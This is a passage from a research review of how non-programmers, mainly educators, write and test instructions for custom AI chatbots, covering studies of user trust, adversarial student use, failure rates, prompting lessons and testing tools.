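The second model has the worse average, but its user gets 100 more right answers as well as 100 more wrong ones, so she is better off if a right answer does more good than a wrong answer does harm, and worse off if it does less. Vafa and colleagues also prove that if one imperfect model is at least as good as another on every question, and the weaker model gets something right, there is a way to choose questions for each model that makes the better one perform worse. The proof assigns the better model a question it gets wrong and the weaker model one it gets right, so it doesn't show that people choose in this way.

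Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's beliefs matched the models' actual answers. They varied how confident a user would have to be before relying on a model, since people should demand more confidence when mistakes are more serious. The table shows three of the eight models, and higher scores mean a better match. Alpaca is a small model from 2023.

| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca | Llama 2, largest version | GPT-4 |
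|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models and Alpaca lowest. At 99%, the order was reversed. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

This reversal deserves caution because the gap at 99% is only 0.013, from a sample of 500 pairs of questions, and the beliefs used in the scores came from BERT. The measure itself is a bigger problem. The score rises with a person's confidence in the model when an answer is correct, and with her doubt when it is wrong. At the 99% threshold, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, and the score is then divided by the largest total the model could have reached. The result is close to the average doubt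 people felt about the questions the model got wrong, however many there were, so making fewer mistakes barely affects GPT-4's score. On this reading, people had about 38% doubt where GPT-4 was wrong and 39% where Alpaca was wrong, so they foresaw neither model's errors well. A user who relied on GPT-4 might still have got far fewer wrong answers.

The formula is more useful than the reversal for thinking about prompts. Better instructions improve the replies a user tests, and they may also lead her to trust the assistant in more situations she hasn't tested. For example, a teacher who has seen her homework helper give excellent algebra hints may open it to geometry, where it might do much worse.

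### Do people update too much or too little?

In other experiments, too, people judged AI by human standards. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people treat an AI's failure at a task humans find easy, or its success at one humans find difficult, as highly informative about its overall performance. People can easily keep to a 60-word limit, so a user who sees the assistant exceed it may dismiss the assistant entirely, even though the error is weak evidence of how well it explains algebra.

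Dreyfuss and Raux found the same pattern outside the laboratory, with an AI that gave parenting advice. Answers that were less like what a human would have said, but no less informative, significantly reduced people's trust in the AI and their later use of it.

However, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a larger and more recent experiment, in which 240 people worked with a simulated AI on checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The AI had a fixed accuracy on each task. Across 7,200 trials, participants decided whether to accept its output or act on their own. As they saw results, they revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

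Suppose someone expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen it succeed in eight of ten trials. After one failure, the count becomes eight successes in eleven, so she should lower her estimate to 73%. Someone who moves half as far would stop at about 76%. That person reacts too little to the failure, unlike someone who gives up on an instruction after one bad reply.

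The two findings can both be true because Biswas and colleagues measured beliefs about general accuracy on a repeated task, while the BotDesigner participants were deciding whether to keep working on one instruction. Stopping after one success is compatible with cautious updating, since someone who already expects the instruction to work needs little further evidence. Giving up after one failure is harder to explain this way. Those participants may have started with low expectations, or they may have concluded that the bot couldn't do what they asked and that more trials wouldn't help.

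Biswas and colleagues also found that people carried some of their belief in the AI from one task to the next. If someone's belief was ten points higher at the end of one task, their starting belief for the next was three to four points higher. A teacher who has had good results from ChatGPT with letters to parents may therefore begin testing her homework helper already partly convinced that it works.

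Her confidence may have another source. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make choices about risk, waiting for money, generosity and simple strategic games. They then asked the same people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for accurate predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had. This tendency was about as strong as it is when people predict other people's choices. People with more experience of generative AI predicted no better.

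Projection would keep people from noticing gaps in their instructions. If the teacher assumes the helper will handle a correct guess as she would, she has no reason to test what it does with one. This is an inference from the experiment, which didn't involve writing or testing prompts.

He and colleagues use a simple model to show that projection can turn an improvement in AI into a loss. In the model, a person believes that the AI will choose

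*ρ* × (her own best choice) + (1 − *ρ*) × (the average person's best choice) + *r* × (the AI's bias),

where the bias is the distance between the AI's actual choice and the average person's best one. Someone who sees the AI accurately has *ρ* = 0 and *r* = 1. A higher *ρ* means that she projects more of her own preferences onto it, and a lower *r* means that she notices less of its bias.

Suppose a person with average preferences notices only half of an AI's bias, and would miss her best choice by 2 units if she decided for herself. If the AI would miss by 10, she expects it to miss by 5 and decides for herself. If a new version would miss by only 3, she expects 1.5 and delegates, so the improved AI leaves her 1 unit worse off. In the same model, people with unusual tastes can do better than typical people because they are less likely to delegate by mistake. The numbers are invented, and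 He and colleagues did not test whether real users suffer such losses. But the model gives a reason not to assume that better AI will make careful testing unnecessary, since it may reduce testing more than it reduces failures.

### When one trial is enough

Someone who wants one letter summarised needs one good summary and doesn't need to know how often her prompt would fail. If the first summary is poor, she can ask again, so even a prompt that works half the time is good enough. Testing it on more letters would waste her time. Much everyday prompting is like this, and a researcher who called it overgeneralisation would be mistaken, because the user has not generalised.

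The defence depends on the user reading each output before it has any effect and being able to recognise a bad one. Users fail to recognise bad outputs more often than people expect, as the PowerPoint and Excel users did in the study by Khurana and colleagues. Checking also takes effort, and people will put in less of it if they think the AI is usually right. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who believes that an AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true rate is 65%. In the model, even this small overestimate increased excessive delegation and widened the range of cases in which the quality of the work fell. A worker who underestimated the AI did more by hand and could miss gains, as can people who give up after one failure.

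Testing is more valuable when more outputs will go unchecked. If 30 pupils each send the homework helper 20 messages a week, a failure rate of 10% means 60 bad replies a week. Thirty test messages at a minute each take half an hour, so even a modest improvement justifies the teacher's time, at least for her pupils. If she spent the same half hour on a prompt that she uses five times a term, reading every result, she would prevent about one bad reply every two terms.

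In principle, one or two trials were not enough for the BotDesigner participants. They were writing instructions for a chatbot that would talk to a cook, and a cook who followed a bad step would ruin the dish before the participant heard about it. In practice, the participants knew there was no cook.

With many prompts, users check the output carefully at first and less carefully later. Someone writes a prompt to summarise one report, reads the summary closely, and is pleased with it. She saves the prompt and uses it again the following Friday. By the tenth week, she is forwarding the summaries to her manager after glancing at the first line. Her evidence that the prompt works is still mostly the one summary she read closely, and she never decided to rely on it for the others.

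## What happened when non-programmers built assistants for other people

Someone who builds an assistant for other people isn't there when it replies, so they can't check the reply the way they could check a weekly summary before forwarding it. The person using the assistant usually can't see its instructions, let alone correct them. A pupil who gets a useless hint from the homework helper can't tell whether the teacher wanted it that way.

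The assistant's users may also want something its author doesn't. The teacher wrote "Never give the answer" because she expects some pupils to ask for it, whereas nobody tries to get round a prompt they wrote for themselves. An author who builds for others therefore has to imagine users who are less cooperative than she is, as well as users who know less.

### A course that kept every conversation

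In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed assistants of this kind from first draft to real use. Eighty-seven educators in higher education took an online course called AI for Learning, designed to take about four hours a week for nine weeks. Halfway through, after lessons on what AI can do, writing prompts and judging output, each had to build a chatbot on Playlab, a non-profit platform where people write system instructions and share the resulting bot through a link. Releasing the bot to its intended users was optional.

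The educators built 214 bots. Most built only one, and the busiest built 13. From February 2025 to July 2026, Playlab stored 713 conversations between authors and their own bots and 125 between authors and other authors' bots. It also stored 902 conversations between 36 released bots and their intended users, who were students, instructors or staff. Together these conversations contain 17,407 messages.

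The study doesn't record whether the educators could program. Most probably couldn't, since the course was non-technical and only 11% of the bots dealt with science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but some probably could. All of the educators had just taken lessons in writing prompts, so people without such lessons might do worse.

### How the researchers labelled the messages

Two researchers independently labelled a random tenth of the bots and conversations, discussed their disagreements and revised their definitions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled all the bots and conversations, quoting the phrase that justified each label. One researcher checked a tenth of its work, including more of the rare and unstable labels than a random sample would have included.

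The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 between the two researchers, depending on the kind of label, and from 0.71 to 0.89 between researcher and model. The 0.71 was for the labels on individual messages, which the failure rates depend on. If the researcher and the model each labeled three quarters of replies as successes, they would agree on 62.5% by chance (0.75² + 0.25²), and a kappa of 0.71 would mean they agreed on about 89%. That is good enough to find large patterns, but a difference of a few percentage points in these results means little.

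### What the educators wrote

Twenty-seven bots still had Playlab's starter template unchanged. In each of the other 187 prompts, educators named at least one task for the bot, most often tutoring. In 71.1% of these prompts, they addressed at least one limitation of AI, usually by restricting the bot's subject or asking for accuracy. They told the bot to withhold direct answers in 32.6% and acknowledged that a model can make things up in 9.6%. Only 1.6% of the prompts covered confidentiality.

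The template had a slot or a ready-made line for some parts of a prompt but not for others.

| Part of the prompt | In the template? | Share of all 214 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Context, such as who the users are | Yes | 90% |
| A role for the bot | Yes | 88% |
| A sequence of steps to follow | Yes | 87% |
| Tone, format or length, in the educator's words | Yes | 66% |
| Prohibitions or limits on scope, in the educator's words | Yes | 50% |
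| Worked examples for the bot to imitate | No | 31% |
| An instruction to reason in visible steps | No | 2% |

The template seems to have shaped what people thought about. Of the prompts where educators wrote no style instruction of their own, 96% kept the template's line asking for "clear and concise responses". Some of the missing prohibitions may be harmless, since a bot that answers syllabus questions has little to withhold. But the instructors in *Bespoke Bots* (2026) consistently named guardrails, course material and teaching strategy as the three things they most wanted to customise, so indifference probably doesn't explain all the omissions.

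Two of the findings are less serious than they look. Blanks such as "You are an expert in ___" remained in 13% of the prompts, but these are probably the 27 untouched templates, which also make up 13% of 214. Most of those were unfinished coursework, and very few reached users. Almost no prompts told the model to reason in steps, but this matters little now that many models do so unasked. The 31% for worked examples is fairly high, given that the people who built a cooking chatbot for Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues avoided examples even after seeing them work.

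### How they tested

| How the author tested | Share of bots | Share of educators who went no further than this on any bot | Share of these bots that other people later used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests and refinements | 14% | 23% | 53% |
| A few deliberate checks | 29% | 38% | 46% |
| Casual exploration | 39% | 23% | 37% |
| No real testing | 19% | 16% | Not given |

The typical educator held three conversations with their own bots, and five educators accounted for half of all such conversations. Some were deliberate checks, such as whether a campus help bot replied in the language of the question. Others were casual exploration, such as telling a physics tutor bot to "teach me something". For 61% of the tested bots, all testing took place before release and within a single day.

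The 14% figure understates how carefully people treated the bots that mattered to them. Building a bot was a course requirement, so people had little reason to refine one that nobody would use. About a fifth of the tested bots that other people went on to use had been refined repeatedly. Playlab also keeps no history of changes to a prompt, so the researchers had to infer refinement from the conversations. Even so, one in five is low for software made for other people. The one-trial habit that researchers had seen in the laboratory evidently persists when the bots have real users.

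### What users did that authors hadn't tried

About 75% of the replies to end users were consistent with the bot's instructions. To see whether the bots' authors had prepared for the messages users sent, Xiao and colleagues sorted the messages by intent and counted each combination of bot and intent once. For example, if several students asked the same physics tutor to give away a solution, that would count as one combination.

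Of the pairs that fitted the bot's purpose, 91% had already come up in the author's own conversations. The researchers called the other 23 pairs adversarial. In these, students asked for answers, asked the bot to write their assignments, raised topics outside its remit, tried to talk it out of its rules, or wanted help disguising AI-written work. The adversarial pairs were spread over 14 of the 36 released bots. Authors had tried six of the 23 pairs, four of which were questions outside the bot's remit.

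This is the basis for the study's headline figure that 74% of adversarial use had gone untested. The figure represents 17 of 23 pairs, and with so few pairs, the true share for educators like these could be anywhere from just over half to nearly nine tenths. It is not the share of adversarial messages that got bad replies. The 91% also makes the educators' testing look more thorough than it was, because a single test message was enough for a pair to count.

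Giving a student the full solution accounted for 38% of the failures that end users encountered, but only 4% of those encountered by the educators who built the bots. End users tried to get answers out of eight bots, but the educators had tried this on only two of them. In 92% of the cases where a bot gave the full solution, its instructions already forbade direct answers. Xiao and colleagues conclude that educators wrote the rule without trying to break it.

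The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers judged each reply against the bot's own instructions, and a bot could hardly fail by giving an answer if its author never forbade giving answers. To learn how well the rule works, we would need to know how often bots with the rule refused when a student asked for the answer.

Most of these failures may also have come from a single bot. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost the same conversations with a different set of labels, after slightly different exclusions. It found that bots gave answers away too early in 8.6% of 900 conversations (about 77). One physics tutor accounted for roughly four fifths of these, giving answers away too early in about 54% of its 113 conversations (about 61). If the tutor gave answers away at least that often when asked, its author would have had about a 90% chance of finding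 the fault by asking for an answer in just three test conversations.

Overall, the amount of testing had almost no correlation with the failure rate (0.05). But a sample of 36 bots could be too small to reveal a moderate benefit, and bot authors may have tested most where the bot was hardest to get right. Xiao and colleagues suspect that what authors tested matters more than how much, and the physics tutor is consistent with this.

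### Stated steps and unstated standards

Failure rates look quite different when measured per conversation. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check each conversation for 29 kinds of fault. On a sample of 45 conversations, its agreement with the researchers' joint verdict had a kappa of 0.85. These were the six most common faults they singled out.

| Fault | Share of 900 conversations |
|---|---|
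| Skipped a step that the instructions required | 53.8% |
| Never explained what it could help with | 33.4% |
| Gave too much content at once | 27.1% |
| Asked several questions at once and lost most of the answers | 21.1% |
| Did something that the instructions forbade | 16.6% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% |

These figures are compatible with the 75% success rate for single replies, because the table counts a conversation if even one reply was bad. The 53.8% may also include steps the bot never reached, such as the closing summary, because more than a quarter of the conversations ended when the student left after one exchange.

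An assistant that skips a required step or does something forbidden has failed to follow what its author wrote. Giving long replies or asking several questions at once instead falls short of a standard that the researchers took from studies of teaching, and an author may never have thought to ask for short replies.

An experiment by the same team helps separate the two. The researchers kept each author's instructions unchanged and added others around them, including general rules (such as asking for one thing at a time) and a list of the author's requirements that a model had extracted. Then 200 American college students, paid to play the intended user, each talked to one of the ten most used bots, either in its original form or with the added instructions. The share of conversations with too many questions at once fell from 27.7% to 1.1%, and the share with too much content fell from 39.7%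 to 7.6%. The share with skipped steps fell less, from 43.9% to 32.2%.

So a general rule, written once by somebody else, nearly removed one fault that authors had probably not thought to forbid. The model still had trouble with the steps that authors had spelled out, even with a reminder. Bots gave answers away too early in 9.8% of conversations with the wrapper and 6.0% without it, though a difference that small could be chance. The improvements may look larger than they are, because the researchers wrote the rules to match the definitions that GPT-5.6 Sol used for scoring.

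The model behind some bots also changed after their authors built them. When the researchers exported the data, nearly nine in ten of the bots ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and neither model existed when the course began in February 2025. Authors who built a bot in the early months probably tested it on one model, and their students then used it on another.

### Why authors don't foresee their users

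Observations of teachers and interviews with them suggest several reasons for the gaps in testing. One is that it is hard to imagine how other people will behave, even for those who know them well. Hedderich, Bazarova and colleagues (2024), in *A Piece of Theatre*, asked 13 people with middle-school teaching experience to build a chatbot that would talk to pupils who had witnessed cyberbullying. The bot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-generation models. The teachers drew a tree of everything a pupil might do at each point and gave sample replies for each case, rather than writing a prompt.

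The teachers had to list the cases to build the tree, and several struggled. One said that an adult's brain works differently. Another had listed joining in and ignoring the bullying, and felt there was "one more option" but couldn't name it. A third teacher tested the finished bot with messages from a simulated pupil who ignored the bullying. The bot couldn't respond properly because the tree had no branch for this, and the teacher asked, "Oh, why didn't I think of that?" A free-text prompt would probably have hidden the gap. Other participants found the listing easy, and many liked how the bot varied their sample replies.

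Some people who build chatbots haven't decided what they want from them. Yoo, Jin and Kim (2025), in *How Do Teachers Create Pedagogical Chatbots?*, interviewed seven Korean schoolteachers. Three had built chatbots before, and two of those three knew web programming. The other four each spent 40 minutes building their first. One of these beginners wasn't sure how a chatbot should handle swearing, a question that testing can't settle.

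All seven teachers tested opportunistically, and they often overlooked how pupils' differing interests and prior knowledge might change a conversation. But four of them tested for misuse by sending inappropriate messages or trying to get round the rules, which few of the American educators seem to have done. This may be because they teach children and expect some pupils to misbehave. One experienced teacher tested her bot by playing two types of pupil she knew from the classroom, the motivated and the unmotivated. The interviewers stepped in when beginners skipped testing, so the beginners would probably have tested less on their own.

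Time is another reason. All seven teachers had spent a lot of time wording and rewording their prompts, and one beginner doubted that she or anyone could keep this up during term. To find out how the bot behaved in a lesson, a teacher has to open and read each pupil's conversation. One of the experienced teachers, who ran a chatbot platform for colleagues, noticed that their feedback seldom went beyond remarks such as "Students enjoyed the chatbot." Teachers who rely on such general impressions will not learn about the cases they failed to foresee, even after those cases have happened.

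People don't always fix a chatbot that fails in testing. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 27 American middle-school teachers about an hour to build and test a chatbot. The teachers wrote the bot's purpose in one box and its rules in another. A model then scored the bots' replies to the teachers' own test messages, after the researchers had checked its scoring on a sample. Twenty-four bots met the standard for answering the message, 19 for following the rules, and 16 for serving the stated purpose.

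The result for purpose is probably too harsh, because a reply passed only if it served most of the purpose the teacher had written down, and a good answer to a narrow question about evaporation wouldn't do that. The result for rules is more informative, since eight bots broke their rules in conversations started by the teachers who had built them. Any teachers who noticed may have run out of time to fix the problem. One teacher found that whether a bot followed its rule depended on the model, because with the same instruction not to give the answer, one model gave it and another didn't.

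### Whether anyone came to harm

The conversation logs don't show how students were affected. They contain no grades, later work or complaints, and the links were anonymous, so nobody can trace what a student did next. An untested case also didn't necessarily go badly, since a model may refuse to write an essay whether or not the assistant's author ever tried asking for one. Xiao and colleagues don't compare failure rates between the adversarial uses that authors had tried and those they hadn't, so their data show a gap in preparation but not how much harm it caused.

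Bots that gave away answers may have hurt students' learning. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which tutoring bots with guardrails produced learning gains and bots without them produced losses. A physics tutor that gives the solution in half its conversations is close to one without guardrails. But its users were adults who could have asked ChatGPT to solve the same problem, so it did little extra harm to students who only wanted the answer. It probably did more harm to students who asked for help in good faith and got a full solution.

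Wrong answers might do more harm than broken teaching rules. Four of the ten busiest bots answered questions about syllabuses and course logistics. A student who gets the wrong due date may hand in work late, and she has no reason to doubt a bot her own instructor set up. Liu and colleagues found incorrect content in about one conversation in ten across all the released bots, but they don't say how serious the errors were or whether anyone acted on them.

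### What went right

Educators built the released bots voluntarily and earned nothing for it. After half of a part-time course, they produced assistants whose replies mostly followed their intentions. Student use followed the academic year, with over a hundred conversations in September 2025 and again in March 2026. In about one conversation in eight, the user came back after a break of more than half an hour, as people do when working through an assignment, which suggests that these users found the bots useful.

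Use was uneven, though. Five bots accounted for 56.4% of the conversations, and half of the released bots had fewer than ten each. A short conversation is hard to interpret because a student who leaves after one reply may have learned the due date or given up.

Other educators on the course also used sixty-three of the bots. Xiao and colleagues count this as a success, and the course had not encouraged it. But these were mostly brief trials. The typical one lasted about a minute, and by Liu and colleagues' count, over a third ended after a single exchange.

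These data are less informative about ordinary workplaces. About a third of the bots were for educators and other staff, with jobs such as drafting learning objectives or redesigning assessments, but only six of the 35 released bots in the *EduWild* data served such users. OpenAI's figures show that companies use custom GPTs heavily, but not how often those GPTs follow their authors' instructions. An office assistant might fail less often in some respects, because a colleague who asks it for a sales summary usually wants what its author wants and can ask the author when the summary looks wrong. That advantage shrinks as the firm grows and disappears when the assistant answers customers.

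### The missing comparison with professionals

None of these studies can show that the educators needed a software developer, because none gave the same job to professional developers and released the assistants they built to the same users.

Professional teams work differently when they have the time. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. All three members had experience of AI development. They collected model conversations from teaching specialists, wrote scoring criteria with them, and combined the specialists' reviews with their own judgement and with scores from a language model. Hardly any teacher building a homework helper could do this. The teaching specialists got tired of the repetitive work and found it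 hard to write criteria because they knew little about AI.

Professionals with less time made some of the same mistakes as the teachers. In *Content-Centric Prototyping of Generative AI Applications*, Subramonyam, Dieber and colleagues (2024) watched 39 designers, engineers and product managers work in teams of three in the summer of 2023. Each team had about an hour to design a tool that wrote marketing copy. The teams tended to fit their designs too closely to the examples in front of them, much as the teachers fitted theirs to the cooperative student they had in mind. The models were older and the task was an exercise, but every team included an engineer.

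A fair comparison would give professional developers and teachers the same brief and the same number of hours, then randomly assign students to use the developers' bots, the teachers' bots, or an ordinary chat assistant with no special instructions, which most students would otherwise use. If the developers' bots skipped steps and gave away answers about as often as the teachers' did, the model or the shortage of time would be a better explanation than lack of training. If the developers' bots failed much less often, a further study could test which of the developers' habits made the difference. One likely candidate is trying to get the bot to break the rules they wrote for it, which a teacher could learn to do in an afternoon.

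## Whether training and better tools improve the results

The fourth view holds that assistants misbehave mainly because the people who write their instructions lack training and good tools, rather than because of plain language or the model. The writer relies on habits she learned from talking to people, and nobody has shown her better ones. She works in an empty text box that doesn't remind her to decide what should happen when a pupil gets the answer right, or to try tricking the helper before she shares the link. If this view is right, schools and software companies can do a good deal about the problem without waiting for a better model. Researchers can test it by checking whether the same people, using the same model, do better after a lesson or with a different tool.

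### Practising requirements instead of wording

Most advice on prompting is about technique, such as giving the model a role, asking it to think in steps or showing it an example. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, argue that software can increasingly apply these techniques automatically, but only users know their own requirements. They therefore built a lesson that teaches only how to state requirements.

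The learner sees a finished program, such as a version of Tetris, and describes what it does, without writing any prompts during the lesson. A chatbot compares her description with a list of requirements written by experts and responds to the most serious defect. For example, it tells her to check the dimensions of the board if she has swapped the rows and columns, or asks what is at the top if she has forgotten the title. When she gets a requirement right, the expert's wording of it appears in a document beside the chat. The software can also build a faulty game that follows her description literally. If she writes "Use keys to move pieces", the pieces might move upwards because she didn't rule that out. The researchers checked a sample of the feedback and found that 88.6% of it was right.

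The trial had 30 participants with little or no background in language technology. Ma and colleagues didn't exclude programmers, and some participants, whose fields ranged from literature to mechanical engineering, could probably program. Half took the new lesson. The other half watched a 20-minute YouTube tutorial on prompting techniques and then practised on the same two tasks with ChatGPT. Both sessions lasted 40 minutes. Before and after the session, everyone wrote prompts to reproduce two small applications, a game and an assistant such as a trip adviser, from examples of how they behaved.

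The score was the average of the percentage of the experts' requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage of the desired features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

| | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement practice | 21.9% | 40.9% | +19.1 |
| Tutorial and free practice | 24.8% | 25.5% | +0.7 |

The difference between the groups was very unlikely to be due to chance. In the group that practised stating requirements, the share stated correctly rose by 25.4 points and output quality rose by 12.7 points. These participants left out an average of 3.2 requirements after the lesson, down from 5.6, although the number they stated wrongly rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. They also spent longer on the second test than the tutorial group (19 minutes against 14) and wrote longer prompts, so some of the gain may have come from trying harder.

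The lesson also changed how people revised their prompts. At the end of the second test, participants could try out their assistant prompt in ChatGPT and edit it. In the tutorial group, five of the 15 changed nothing and eight changed only superficial things such as wording or grammar. In the group that had the lesson, eight of the 15 changed what the prompt required, and five of those eight succeeded completely. This result suggests that people can fairly quickly unlearn the habit of rewording prompts that lack information, which had left students stuck in the study by Lucchetti and colleagues.

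Ma and colleagues then tested whether software or a better model could replace the lesson. When they ran the prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular GPT that rewrites prompts, the tutorial group gained 7.3 points, still well short of 19.1. Prompt Maker could add a common requirement, such as a message for a tied game, but it never added an unusual one, such as crossing out the winning cells, unless the participant had mentioned it. It also introduced errors. Four of the five people who asked for a list lettered A, B, C got a numbered list instead.

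When o3-mini, a stronger model, followed the original prompts, the gain from requirement practice grew to 23 points, while the tutorial group gained only 2. The stronger model was better at following written requirements, so people who had written more of their requirements benefited more. At least for these two models, skill in writing requirements was more valuable with the more advanced one.

This is the best evidence for the fourth view, but it supports a fairly narrow claim. The participants had an application to copy, and they learned to notice and write down more of what they could see. The mathematics teacher has no finished homework helper to look at, so she has to decide how hers should behave. Half of the score also measured exactly what the lesson had participants practice. Even after the lesson, the average score was 41% and the best was 63%.

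### A lesson that raised confidence more than skill

Many schools could fit in a short lesson on prompting, whereas few have a tutoring system that uses a list of expert requirements. Tran and colleagues tested a 45-minute lesson with first-year engineering students, most of whom were not enrolled in a programming course. The lesson taught them to request a short Python program by stating the input, the expected output and the steps between them, then giving an example. It also covered unusual inputs, such as an empty list, and how to revise a prompt that had failed. The students practised on three problems. A control group spent 45 minutes learning to trace what Python code does.

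Each student had eight problems to solve by prompting, both before and after. As in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the screen showed inputs and expected outputs, and the student had to describe the program in words. The results below are for the 55 students in the analysis, except for confidence, which is based on 53 students and converted to a 100-point scale.

| | Prompting lesson | Code tracing |
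|---|---|---|
| Change in test score | +10.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Change in confidence | +35.4 points | +21.9 points |

The test scores differed by about three quarters of a problem. If the lesson had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time, just above the usual limit for statistical significance. The true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to a problem and a half. This does not show that the lesson failed, and the estimated advantage is larger than the benefit associated with substantial extra programming experience. More seriously, only the prompting group practised the kind of problems used in the test, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with the format. The tutorial group in the trial by Ma and colleagues did practise on similar tasks.

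The difference in confidence was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have made students much more confident in a skill they had improved only a little. But the control group's confidence also rose by more than a fifth of the scale, even though nobody had taught these students to prompt and their scores hardly changed. Perhaps just spending half an hour attempting prompting problems makes people feel more capable, regardless of how well they do.

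But some of the increase in confidence may have been justified, because students may have been underconfident at first. In the prompting group, confidence rose from about 33 to about 68 out of 100, while the share of problems solved rose from 46% to 57%. Confidence and the share of problems solved are different measures, so comparing these figures can't establish whether anyone ended up overconfident.

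A gap between confidence and skill would matter most for people who build assistants for others. A lesson that slightly improves a teacher's prompt could still leave her pupils worse off if it also persuades her to skip testing it. Tran and colleagues didn't measure how much students tested, so their study doesn't show whether this happens. One remedy is to teach testing along with prompt writing, which Ma and colleagues recommend because many of their participants never tried to produce a tied game and so didn't notice that their prompts lacked a message for one.

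### Comparing replies and writing down criteria

Software can also make testing easier for people without training. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes tools, including the visual toolkit ChainForge, that organize versions of a prompt, run them in batches and let the user compare the outputs. The teacher could use such a tool to send the same 20 pupil messages to two versions of her instructions and read the replies in pairs.

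This would make her choice between them much more reliable. In the earlier example of two wordings that work 60% and 80% of the time, one trial of each usually ended in a draw. With 20 trials of each, the better wording comes out ahead about 89% of the time, but she has to read 40 replies.

A user who doesn't want to read all the replies herself could write down what makes a good one and have a language model score them, as several of the researchers cited above did. Ma and colleagues name two tools, EvalLM and EvalGen, that help users evaluate prompts by eliciting criteria from them. Written criteria also help the user apply the same standard while she changes the prompt's wording. Without them, she may approve a reply that she would have rejected a day earlier.

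However, people revise their criteria as they read. The teacher might begin by requiring each reply to ask exactly one question. The twelfth reply asks, "So what do you get when you divide 21 by 3?" This is one question, but it leaves the pupil only the arithmetic, so the teacher adds a criterion that replies should leave some of the reasoning to the pupil. She then has to reread the first 11 replies, which she approved under the old rule. An automatic scorer that still uses the old criteria will keep giving the helper high scores.

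Some evidence suggests that experienced users change their standards in this way. Of the 12 people who tried the tool built by Zhang and colleagues, eight said that its menus of alternatives had shown them possibilities they hadn't thought of. *Promptile* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users and found that they often refined their instructions in response to the model's output. Written criteria are therefore best treated as a draft. Many people can't yet supply a complete list if a tool requires one before showing any output.

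These tools also need test messages. An author who writes her own will tend to leave out the same situations she left out of her instructions, so she still has to think of them without help.

Wan and colleagues built Promptile, a system that searches a user's old conversations for instructions that seem to have worked, checks them against the model's replies and the user's later feedback, and offers them again when a similar task comes up. One participant thought a prompt that performs poorly wasn't worth saving. But people often credit a success to the last change they made when it was only luck, and such a system could preserve these mistaken beliefs along with the good advice. Wan and colleagues report that the recovered instructions brought outputs closer to what users wanted, but they tested Promptile on stored conversations, which doesn't show how people would behave when using it.

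### Correcting a reply instead of writing a rule

Teachers have little practice writing rules for software, but they correct pupils' work every day. *PromptDecipher* (Koyama, Xiao and Stamper, 2026) describes a tool built around this skill. For the homework helper, it works as follows.

1. The teacher describes the bot, chooses a model and uploads course materials if she wishes.
2. She opens a chat with a simulated pupil. She can choose one who behaves as expected, one who is struggling or one who goes off topic.
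3. She reads the bot's reply and either marks it as a pass or edits it. Suppose the pupil says that x is 7 and the bot replies, "Correct, well done!" The teacher changes this to "How could you check that?"
4. A language model compares the two replies and infers what she wanted, perhaps that the bot should ask pupils to check an answer instead of confirming it.
5. The software proposes a small change to the system instructions and displays it like an edit in a word processor. She decides whether to accept it.
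6. The software runs the cases she has already passed again, and warns her if any of them has got worse.
7. She repeats the cycle until she is satisfied, and then publishes the bot.

The tool blocks publication until she has done some testing. According to the paper's text, she must complete at least one cycle of correction, but in its diagram every test case must pass. The difference matters because she could complete a single cycle and still be judging the bot by one conversation.

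The design addresses several of the habits researchers have observed. The teacher has to look at the bot's replies before her pupils do, and the automatic re-runs catch regressions that people rarely check for by hand. She also doesn't need to know in advance that confirming an answer is a problem, because she can see it in the bot's reply.

Somebody still has to turn the correction into a rule, and one corrected reply can fit several rules. The rule could be that the helper never confirms an answer, that it confirms one once the pupil has checked it, or that it answers every message with a question. The software picks one, and a teacher in a hurry may accept it without noticing the others. The underspecification is then in her example instead of her sentence. The re-runs check only the cases on her list, and she can still mark every reply as a pass.

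Koyama and colleagues' demonstration paper presents a design and reasons to expect it to help, but no trial. Beforehand, they examined 121 chatbots built by instructors and found almost no systematic testing, much as Xiao and colleagues found with their educators. They scheduled a deployment for autumn 2026 in a course for hundreds of higher-education instructors, to see whether correcting replies leads to more testing and better prompts than the usual way of working. More testing alone would be weak evidence of success, because the software requires it. Stronger evidence would be that the bots followed their instructors' intentions more often in conversations with real students.

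### Sliders and menus in place of words

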